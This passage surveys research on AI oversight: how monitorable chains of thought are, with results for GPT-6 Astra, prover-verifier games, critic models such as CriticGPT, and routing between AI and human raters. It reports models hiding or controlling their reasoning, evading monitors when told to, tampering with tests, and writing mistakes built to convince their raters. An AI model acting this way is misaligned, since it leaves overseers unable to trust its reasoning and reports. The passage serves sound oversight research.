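- **Process.** They choose problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of two theorems. The monitor has to find evidence that the model used one of them.
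- **Outcome.** They choose tasks where the result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but all its tests pass, the model must have tampered with something, and the monitor has to find evidence of that decision.

The score is the monitor's hit rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would score 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how common misbehavior is, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

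Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and answers. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale Guan and colleagues tested did not lower the scores much, which is evidence that such training does not always make reasoning unreadable.

Rewarding or penalising the chain of thought itself is riskier. When Guan's team deliberately did this, monitorability fell. Baker and colleagues had already warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that penalising visible bad reasoning can teach a model to conceal it. The penalty applies only to bad reasoning that the monitor can see, so a model can avoid the penalty by leaving that reasoning out while behaving just as badly.

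### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the difference to shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needs and were sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought, but it remained in some cases. In one test, a patient's opinion in the request changed Astra's answers to health questions, but the chain of thought gave what looked like a reason independent of that opinion.

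Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's final answers to the health questions more often mentioned relying on the patient's opinion. But in a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid the leaked figures less skilfully. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

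Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. The researchers asked models to follow instructions such as avoiding certain words while reasoning. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one case, Astra was told to think about something other than the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then correctly identified a historical official. A checker reading that text would have learned nothing about how Astra reached its answer.

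OpenAI is investigating what caused the increase in control, and is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. The increase came largely during reinforcement learning and coincided with a growing ability to do tasks without any written reasoning. If that ability is the main cause, avoiding penalties on the chain of thought won't be enough to preserve it as evidence.

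Outside experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) had a related worry about looped Transformers, a design that reuses parts of the network to do more computation before each word. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that models' reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause the increase in control.

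OpenAI says Astra is nevertheless better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. These counts depend on what share of serious cases the monitor catches, as well as on how often each model misbehaves. If Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor must have caught less than half as large a share of Astra's cases. That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting someone's data, but harder to rule out for subtler ones. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, but saw no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text.

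All these measurements used AI monitors, so we can't assume the figures apply to people. Neither an AI monitor nor a person can learn anything from an empty chain of thought. But lengthening chains of thought again might restore much of the evidence for an AI monitor while giving a person more text than they can use. Many outsiders can't read the original chains of thought anyway. When Roytburg and colleagues did their study, the interfaces for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's leading models supplied only summaries.

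### When fewer errors outweigh subtler ones

A model whose errors are harder to see can still be safer to rely on if it makes far fewer of them. The corrected training run, which cut the error rate from 51% to 28%, gives a rough illustration. If people had missed 46.7% of the errors before training, as they did in the original study with the general reward model, undetected errors would have been about 24% of all answers. If the miss rate had then risen to 70.2%, as it did in the original study, undetected errors would still have fallen to about 20%. Training would have increased them only if the miss rate had exceeded 85%.

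This calculation combines two experiments with different models, so it only shows that the improvement in accuracy could easily have been large enough. It also treats all errors as equally harmful. If the subtle mistakes are security holes and the obvious ones are typos, a smaller total could still do more damage.

Wen and colleagues also trained their models with a reward for true correctness instead of one that imitated human approval. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less. On the programming task, people's confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. On the question task, the arguments were generally unconvincing and often left people unsure, because nothing in training had rewarded good explanations. So rewarding correctness avoids some of the pressure to persuade, but it doesn't by itself produce answers that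 people can check.

Approval ratings can rise because a model has got better or because its mistakes have got more convincing, and a developer can't tell which from the ratings alone. Looking through a few examples may not help, since the developer can be fooled in the same way as the raters. To find out, the developer needs to take outputs from before and after training that are known to be right or wrong, and compare how many of the wrong ones ordinary raters accept.

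## Training models to give checkable answers

Rewarding a model for approval can teach it to write convincing mistakes, and rewarding it for correct answers doesn't make those answers easy to check. Developers could instead reward answers that a weaker checker can judge correctly. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so most researchers working on this idea use a small model as the checker when they train a large one, and hope that whatever helps the small model will also help people.

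### Provers and verifiers

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed a training game in which one neural network argues for an answer and another decides whether to accept it. The idea comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a weak but honest verifier that a claim is true. A proof system needs two properties:

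- completeness: if the claim is true, some prover can always convince the verifier
- soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier

In signal detection terms, a complete verifier raises no false alarms when a right answer comes with a good argument, and a sound verifier never misses an error. A verifier can have one property without the other. For example, it would be complete but not sound if it accepted everything, and the reverse if it rejected everything. Soundness is more demanding than a high hit rate, which averages over the errors a checker happens to see, because a sound verifier must catch an error even when it comes with the most misleading argument anyone could write.

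In one of Anil's experiments, each image was a grid of 100 squares with a small red or blue plus sign somewhere in it. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue but could look at only part of the image. The prover saw the whole image and earned a reward whenever the verifier answered "blue". The verifier learned to look where the prover pointed and to accept only if it found a blue plus there. When the plus was red, the prover pointed to the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

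Anil's team then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to get false claims accepted, but the verifier still rejected nearly all of them. They ran the same test on a second verifier, which had trained with a prover that always supported the right answer. It accepted every false claim, because its training had never penalised it for accepting whatever the prover sent.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the verifier commits to a way of checking before it sees the problem, and the prover then adapts to it. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that contain no information, since a useful message would also help the verifier reject false claims. If the verifier already knows the problem when it commits, it can choose to always answer "yes" or always answer "no", whichever is right, and never learn to check anything. If both commit at once, good checking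 is a stable outcome, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover.

### The game with language models

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the game to OpenAI models solving school arithmetic problems. The prover writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and the verifier scores how likely the answer is to be right. Both models belong to the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

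They call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check, and they define legibility by adapting the two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness now means that the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a model of the same kind could write. Nobody expects a real model to achieve either perfectly, so the researchers looked for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and is hard to fool.

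A single prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role it has to solve the problem and explain each step. In the sneaky role it has to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out.

One round of training goes as follows:

1. The researchers take half of the problems and collect equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, written by the starting prover and the provers from earlier rounds.
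2. They train the verifier on these solutions, starting again from its original state.
3. They reset the prover too, give it a random role for each problem in the other half, and use reinforcement learning to raise its reward, which depends on the verifier's scores.
4. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
5. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin the next round.

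Step 4 in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) is the early stopping rule. If training continues for too long, the helpful and sneaky solutions differ so much in style that a tiny model can tell them apart. Kirchner's team suspects that such solutions no longer teach the verifier to check anything. The whole procedure ends when the sneaky prover can no longer write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

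The verifier learns by comparing a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. If V is its score for a solution, the loss that training tries to reduce is

−log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)) + λ × V²

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the right solution scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, the first term is about 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the first term is about 2.13. The second term, with a small constant λ, keeps the scores near zero. Without it, adding 100 to every score for a problem would not change the loss.

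To reward the prover, the researchers subtract the average score of a batch of solutions from each score. A solution below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gains the difference if it suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and loses the difference if it doesn't. In this invented batch of four solutions to one problem, the average score is 0.5:

| Verifier's score | Difference from average | Final answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
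|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2.5 | Wrong | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | +0.5 | Right | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | −2.5 | Right | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses most for a convincing mistake, and also loses for a right solution that the verifier finds unconvincing.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1 the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3 it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Someone who checked only the multiplication would catch the first mistake but miss the second.

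### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has the right goal. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier commits to a strategy first, knowing that the prover will respond as well as it can, and neither side can then do better by changing its strategy. Completeness and soundness both hold at any such equilibrium, and whenever both hold, such an equilibrium exists.

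At the equilibrium, the verifier's loss is zero, so it correctly judges every solution the provers give it. No other wrong solution can fool it either, because the sneaky prover would then get a higher reward by writing that solution, and this would not be an equilibrium. The helpful prover answers every problem correctly, because it would get a higher reward by replacing any wrong answer with a correct one.

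Real models break several of the assumptions:

- The prover in the theorem can use any rule that assigns a solution to each problem. A language model can learn only some of these rules, and its output is partly random.
- The proof needs a verifier that could judge every solution correctly, but the method is meant for verifiers that are too weak for that.
- A solution that suits the role must always earn more than one that doesn't. The reward used in the experiment breaks this rule, since a wrong solution slightly above the average can cost the helpful prover only 0.2, while a right one below the average costs it 1.
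- The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training will find it.

The team deliberately violated the third assumption by testing a reward that always prioritized the provers' roles. With this reward, the helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote in distinct styles, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

Human verifiers also make mistakes during a check, which the classical theory ignores. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) restates the two properties for a person who questions a model about a claim and checks the details one at a time. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough passes. If the task limits how often a false claim can pass a check and how often the person errs, the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model writes.

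Suppose a false claim fails one check in ten, and the person checking notices every failure but also wrongly fails 1% of the checks that should pass. If the checks are independent, a false claim survives 30 of them about 3% of the time, but a true claim survives only 74% of the time. More checks would let through fewer false claims but reject more true ones. Splitting a review into small checks therefore helps only if each check becomes easy enough to offset the larger number of checks. Zhang and colleagues had no human participants, so someone would still have to measure people's error rates for each kind of task.

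### What happened to human judgement

To test whether people benefit, Kirchner's team gave 75 paid raters 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or notes. Each rater saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so someone who accepted everything would score 50%. The solutions came from the starting model, from a model trained only to get the right answer, and from the helpful prover in different rounds of the game. The team excluded four raters who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

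Training models only for correctness made their solutions harder to judge. The solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and late in training became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging these highly optimised solutions as judging less optimised ones.

The game prevented this. Over the rounds, raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they did about as well on these as on the starting model's solutions, while the prover had become considerably more accurate than the starting model.

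But the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did from correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the model's final accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% after correctness-only training. Given the halved gain, this would mean that the starting model got about 40% right.

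On these figures, the benefit to the checker may only just cover the tax. Suppose raters misjudge 20% of the checkable model's solutions, right and wrong alike, and 40% of the other model's. For every 100 problems, they would accept:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable model (60% right) | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 |
| Correctness-only model (80% right) | 48 of 80 | 8 of 20 |

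Raters accept the same number of answers from both models. The 20% is invented, but raters would miss the same number of errors from each model whatever the rate, because the correctness-only model makes half as many mistakes and raters miss twice the share of them. If raters misjudged only 10% and 20% of answers, they would accept 64 right answers from the correctness-only model and 54 from the other. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure covers false alarms as well as misses.

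Correctness-only training may also have harmed people's judgement less than it appeared to in the test. The researchers graded solutions by the final answer alone but asked raters to judge the whole solution, so a rater who rejected a right answer because the working made no sense would apparently have been counted as wrong. Raters might also have coped better with the long solutions if they had been given ten minutes and a calculator.

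The method worked only with verifiers of certain sizes. Results were similar when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover stayed accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a tiny verifier may be unable to check the work, and that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They can't rule out that poor training settings caused these failures. The results also don't show where a human checker would fall on this scale.

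The paper also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This would support the idea that people and small models are fooled by the same mistakes, but it comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues warn may be flawed. Ten raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

All the problems were school arithmetic, where the question contains everything a checker needs and solutions follow standard patterns. Training also requires known answers, both to teach the verifier and to reward the prover. For questions without them, developers would have to hope that the clearer style carries over, which the study did not test. Roytburg and colleagues give some reason for caution. In mathematics and logic, they found that reasoning that helped small models finish a problem was also easier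 for weak AI monitors to verify, but the link was weaker for reasoning that depends on facts.

### Separating the answer from the write-up

Some of the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write checkable answers, may arise because the same text has to help the prover find the answer and help the checker judge it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to write up the solution, and Kim and Lee built a game that does this.

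A solver is first trained only for correct answers and then frozen. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it has to argue for a wrong answer, and it is given the correct one so that it can avoid it. The verifier learns to separate right solutions from wrong ones, as before.

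Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness so that the verifier must accept every correct solution from the faithful translator, but the solver can be wrong on some problems. They prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts every translation with a correct answer, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. This proof also assumes that a perfect verifier is possible.

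They tested the method on school arithmetic, with a small Llama 2 model as solver and translator and a smaller Qwen2 model as verifier. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows:

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover had to write a checkable solution without reasoning first. The translations generally became shorter and more structured, but no people judged them, so it isn't known whether they are easier to check.

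A translation counts as faithful here if it has the same final answer, even if the argument is entirely new. This matters most when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. Restating the faulty step more clearly should help a checker find it, but replacing it with a smoother step may hide an error that the original would have revealed.

In the theorem, the faithful translator even gets a higher reward for making a wrong answer convincing, and only the perfect verifier prevents harm. The reward Kim and Lee used in practice is more sensible. When the solver is wrong, this reward penalises a translation more the further its score is above the average. But it also penalises translations that score below the average, so the translator isn't rewarded for making the mistake obvious.

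A translator could also repair the solver's reasoning without saying so, as GPT-6 Astra did when it translated a faulty proof into Lean. That would mislead anyone who wants to know how the solver reached its answer. Researchers could measure both problems by inserting known mistakes into the solver's steps and counting how many remain after translation.

### Writing with a weaker partner

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) try to prevent a model's reasoning from becoming hard to follow. During training, the main model writes each solution together with a frozen copy of its starting version, and a coin flip decides which of them writes each word. The main model earns a reward only if the joint solution has the right answer, so it earns less if it drifts into a shorthand that the copy can't continue.

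On competition mathematics, a small tandem-trained Qwen3 model working alone was about as accurate as one trained the ordinary way. The researchers then had each model alternate reasoning steps with the weaker partner, allowing four attempts per problem. The tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, and the ordinarily trained model kept 94.3%.

These figures show that the weaker model can work with the reasoning, but not that it can judge whether the reasoning is correct. Jiao and colleagues note that the pair can succeed even if the weaker model doesn't understand its partner, for instance because one corrects the other's mistakes. They also found that the weaker model could predict the main model's words slightly better after tandem training, but a wrong step in familiar language can be as predictable as a right one.

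### Penalising the errors people miss

Of these methods, only the one by Kirchner and colleagues has been tested for whether people can judge the results. The test supports the fairly narrow claim that training against a small model can keep arithmetic solutions from becoming harder for hurried people to judge. Nobody has shown the same for code, factual answers or the work of agents.

Developers can measure which errors people miss, rather than using a model as a stand-in for people, and penalise those errors more. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, did this for models that answer questions about images. They built a dataset of 2,728 examples, called ITHV. To find out how hard each false statement was to spot, they had five volunteers from a pool of 65 judge it against its image, with a 20-second limit.

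The share of volunteers who rejected false claims varied a lot, even for the same picture. All of them rejected a claim that a boy had a toy gun, but only 40% rejected one that mistook his dummy for a blue sweet. For a picture of a boat under a cloudy sky, 80% rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, and only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden. Pang's team calls errors obvious if people usually catch them quickly, and elusive if people often miss them or take a long time to catch them.

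Their training method, DAPO-V, adds a penalty to an existing reinforcement learning method called DAPO. If a is the share of volunteers who judged the statement correctly, the rewards are

right answer: 1

wrong answer: −k × (1 − a)

With k at its usual starting value of 0.5, a wrong answer about the boat's material gets −0.4, while one about the toy gun gets 0. The training program sets a limit on the average of these weighted errors. It raises k when the average is over the limit and lowers k when the average is within it.

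The penalty depends on how hard people found the question, not on how convincing the model's wrong answer is. So the method works mainly by making the model right more often on questions where people are poor checkers, which is the opposite of what selection by approval does.

The human test used a model called LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B in three versions. Each version described the same images, and the researchers picked out 100 false sentences per version. Ten people then judged whether sentences matched their images, without knowing which version had written them. The last row of the table multiplies each version's overall error rate on the dataset by the share of false sentences that people missed:

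| | Base model | Accuracy-only training | DAPO-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, whole dataset | 39.3% | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Wrong answers, elusive errors | 67.3% | 43.2% | 34.9% |
| False sentences people detected | 70.0% | 60.0% | 77.2% |
| Average time per judgement | 12.4 s | 13.2 s | 11.8 s |
| Rough estimate of undetected errors | 11.8% | 9.1% | 4.8% |

Accuracy-only training made the remaining errors harder to spot, but it seems to have reduced the number that people miss. It would have increased that number only if people had missed more than 52% of the remaining errors. DAPO-V makes almost as many errors as the accuracy-only version, so most of its advantage in the last row comes from people detecting more of them.

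The two rates behind this estimate come from different tasks. The error rates are for questions in the dataset, many of them built around false statements. The detection rates are for free descriptions that the model wrote after the researchers told it to describe each image "boldly" and guess at unclear details. The test doesn't measure how often each version makes mistakes in ordinary descriptions, so the last row is only a rough comparison.

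The detection rates are uncertain. If we cautiously treat each sentence as a single observation, the 17-point gap between accuracy-only training and DAPO-V is larger than chance would usually produce, but neither version differs clearly from the base model. The researchers also had to find the false sentences themselves, so participants never saw any errors the researchers missed. The true detection rates are probably lower, perhaps especially for the version with the subtlest errors.

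Pang and colleagues included one true sentence for every ten false ones to discourage people from rejecting everything, but they left the verdicts on true sentences out of both published measures, so readers can't tell how often people wrongly rejected them. Participants didn't know which version had produced each sentence, so a generally suspicious person should have rejected more sentences from all three versions. But if DAPO-V's sentences sound less plausible whether they are true or false, people would also reject more of its true ones, and the higher detection rate would not mean that they were better at telling true sentences from false ones.

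On the dataset itself, all three models tested scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher on the elusive questions with DAPO-V than with accuracy-only training. For two of them, a simpler version with a fixed penalty had slightly higher overall accuracy, so concentrating on the errors people miss can slightly lower accuracy on other questions. The method also needs several human verdicts for each question it weights. Those verdicts may become outdated as the model improves and starts to make mistakes that the volunteers never saw.

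## AI critics and assistants for the human judge

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and give the person checking its output a second model, called a critic, which points out possible faults. The person then decides which faults are real.

Finding a bug in 200 lines of code may take an hour, but if someone says that line 140 fails on an empty list, confirming it takes a minute. A critic can therefore be useful even if many of its claims are false, as long as the person can test them quickly. But when the critic misses an error, the person has no claim to test. Suppose a person alone misses 50% of errors, the critic misses 40%, and these misses are independent. Together they miss 20% if the person confirms every real error the critic reports and still searches as hard as before for others, but 40% if the person only checks the critic's claims.

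### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on critiques people had written. The model also wrote the summaries it criticised, each covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

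Labellers then listed as many faults as they could find in summaries of longer passages. In half the conditions they also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Some summaries came from the model and some from people, including people who had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to spot. The writers of these misleading summaries later judged which of the labellers' critiques were valid:

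| | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (implied) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

With critiques, labellers found more real faults but also reported more false ones. They objected to 78% of the model's own summaries when they had critiques and 54% when they didn't. Some of that increase may have come from labellers being more willing to object, but the results on planted flaws are better evidence that critiques helped them notice flaws they would have missed. Labellers took only slightly longer with critiques, mainly because they had more faults to write down.

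### Training a critic with planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI critic for computer code based on GPT-4. The main steps were:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and describes it as if they had found it in a code review. They also check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
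2. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one made from their own description. They rate whether each critique caught the bug, whether it invented problems or raised trivial ones, and how good it is overall.
3. The researchers use the overall rankings to train the critic by RLHF.

Planting a bug gives the contractor something specific to look for in a critique. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse in automated tests.

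A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + L × number of passages criticised

Suppose a critique with two complaints scores 1.0 and one with five complaints scores 0.4. If L adds 0.1 per complaint, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher. If L adds 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data for a model that writes code.

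### The person, the critic and both together

The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. The researchers also compared critiques of programs with natural bugs, which an earlier rater had already noticed:

| | Person alone | CriticGPT alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | Lowest | Higher | About the same as CriticGPT |
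| Invented or trivial problems | Fewest | Most | In between |
| How often raters preferred the critique to a person's | | 62.8% | 60.4% |

People working with CriticGPT started from its critique. They often deleted some of its comments but less often added their own. They seem to have mostly filtered its comments, which would explain why people and CriticGPT together were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone but reported fewer nonexistent problems.

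These comparisons measure the quality of the critiques, not of the person's final verdict on the code. McAleese's team tested verdicts in another experiment, giving contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a hard competition problem, without running either. An early critic did not help them significantly. The researchers sampled many programs to get each pair but only one critique per program, so the critic may have needed more attempts.

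The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Reviewers without critiques rated about 6% of "flawless" answers similarly badly. The 24% is a share of only the answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% is a share of all the answers reviewed without critiques. If the critic had reported problems in only a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total. The critic is probably useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but the figures don't show that it exposed four times as many errors.

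### Critics in daily use

CriticGPT read short pieces of code in isolation. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole code base and run programs, which helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms.

The company deliberately lets this reviewer miss some bugs to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if

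(chance it is right × cost saved) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

is above zero. Suppose a real bug would cost an hour to fix later, checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is then worth making if it has at least about a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a typo that would save two minutes is never worth a five-minute check. When the critic's scores serve as a reward in training, no person has to read the false alarms, and OpenAI prefers a more sensitive critic.

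Authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent. This suggests that many comments were useful, although authors may accept a comment without checking it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee. That would be a serious problem at a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where AI reviews had spread to most pull requests while human comments became rarer.

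More recent tools also help people look through large numbers of outputs. *ExCritique* (2026) tested an interactive display for finding faults in AI-written explanations and in the automatic scores given to them. In a short timed task, participants identified more problematic examples with the display than with a simpler tool. This could be partly because they were more willing to call an example problematic.

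### Sending each item to the better judge

A critic works alongside the person on every item. Alternatively, an AI rater can judge the items it is sure about and send the rest to people. This can produce better results than the AI or people could alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that such gains are uncommon when the AI is the stronger judge.

Suppose an AI judges 88% of 1,000 items correctly, and people judge 75% correctly, no matter how sure the AI is. People judge the 200 items the AI is unsure about, and the AI judges the rest.

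| | Confidence is informative | Confidence is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the 800 items it is sure about | 95% | 88% |
| AI's accuracy on the other 200 | 60% | 88% |
| Correct verdicts, AI alone | 880 | 880 |
| Correct verdicts, people alone | 750 | 750 |
| Correct verdicts with routing | 760 + 150 = 910 | 704 + 150 = 854 |

In the second case, people replace verdicts that were usually right with less accurate ones. Routing can also lower accuracy when the AI's confidence is informative. If people found the same 200 items hard and got only 55% of them right, routing would give 870 correct verdicts, again fewer than the AI alone.

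Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 factual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. Three trained fact-checkers had voted on whether each sentence was accurate. The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the rater 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the majority verdict. They measured the rater's confidence in that verdict as the share of remaining attempts that agreed with it.

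The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences. Online workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result. Routing also leaves confident mistakes unchecked. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors and that more than half of them, about 125, never reached a person because the AI was more confident about those sentences. An organisation using this method would need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts to estimate how many are wrong.

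### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people with the items it was unsure about, even though it was worse at judging them. They compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using separate groups of about 70 people. The forms used different combinations of search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts and the AI's stated confidence, and one showed arguments for both verdicts.

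Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was as follows for three of the groups. The last group's figure for wrong verdicts is implied by the others:

| What people saw | All sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

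If we count a disagreement with the AI's verdict as a flag, d′ is about 0.9 without assistance, 1.2 with the quotes and 1.0 with the full output. The quotes made people somewhat better at telling the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones, while the reasoning and verdicts mainly made them agree with the AI more often.

Three forms led to statistically clear over-reliance:

- quotes, reasoning and verdicts
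- the same with the AI's confidence added
- the overall verdict and confidence, without quotes or reasoning

A wrong verdict shown alone also lowered accuracy, but not significantly. Neither search results without selected quotes nor the two-sided arguments made a detectable difference, so people may have ignored both.

The researchers had warned participants repeatedly that the assistance could be misleading. They also tried paying a bonus for accuracy. Among people working without assistance, the bonus improved accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without the bonus), but it didn't reduce over-reliance among people who saw verdicts. All forms of assistance made people slower.

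The advantage of the quotes is less certain than the table suggests. Of the nine comparisons with the unassisted group, only the one for quotes was significant (p = 0.023), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The quotes were also not significantly better than most of the forms that included reasoning or verdicts. Still, Irons et al. and Si et al. also found that people missed fewer errors with source passages than with an AI's explanation.

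Much of the apparent gain from quotes may have come from practice. When people rated the quotes condition again, with enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote, routing reached 91.3%. But that round was open to people who had already taken part, and the researchers compared it with ratings from the first, unassisted round. In a later round with a fresh comparison group, routing reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotes. On the 280 difficult sentences in that round, people without assistance got 74.1% right, and those who saw the full output with confidence got 70.0%.

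If AI raters keep improving, people may outperform them on fewer and fewer items. In an online discussion of the work, one commenter argued that if an AI could predict what a human committee would decide, the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues replied that people would still need to check whether the AI's predictions were accurate.

### Combining several people

Majority voting is the simplest way to combine human judgements. In the DeepMind experiments on real AI outputs, it raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% with about five or six ratings per sentence (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%). If five raters were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The real gain was smaller, presumably because some sentences misled most of the raters. Adding more raters does little for those sentences.

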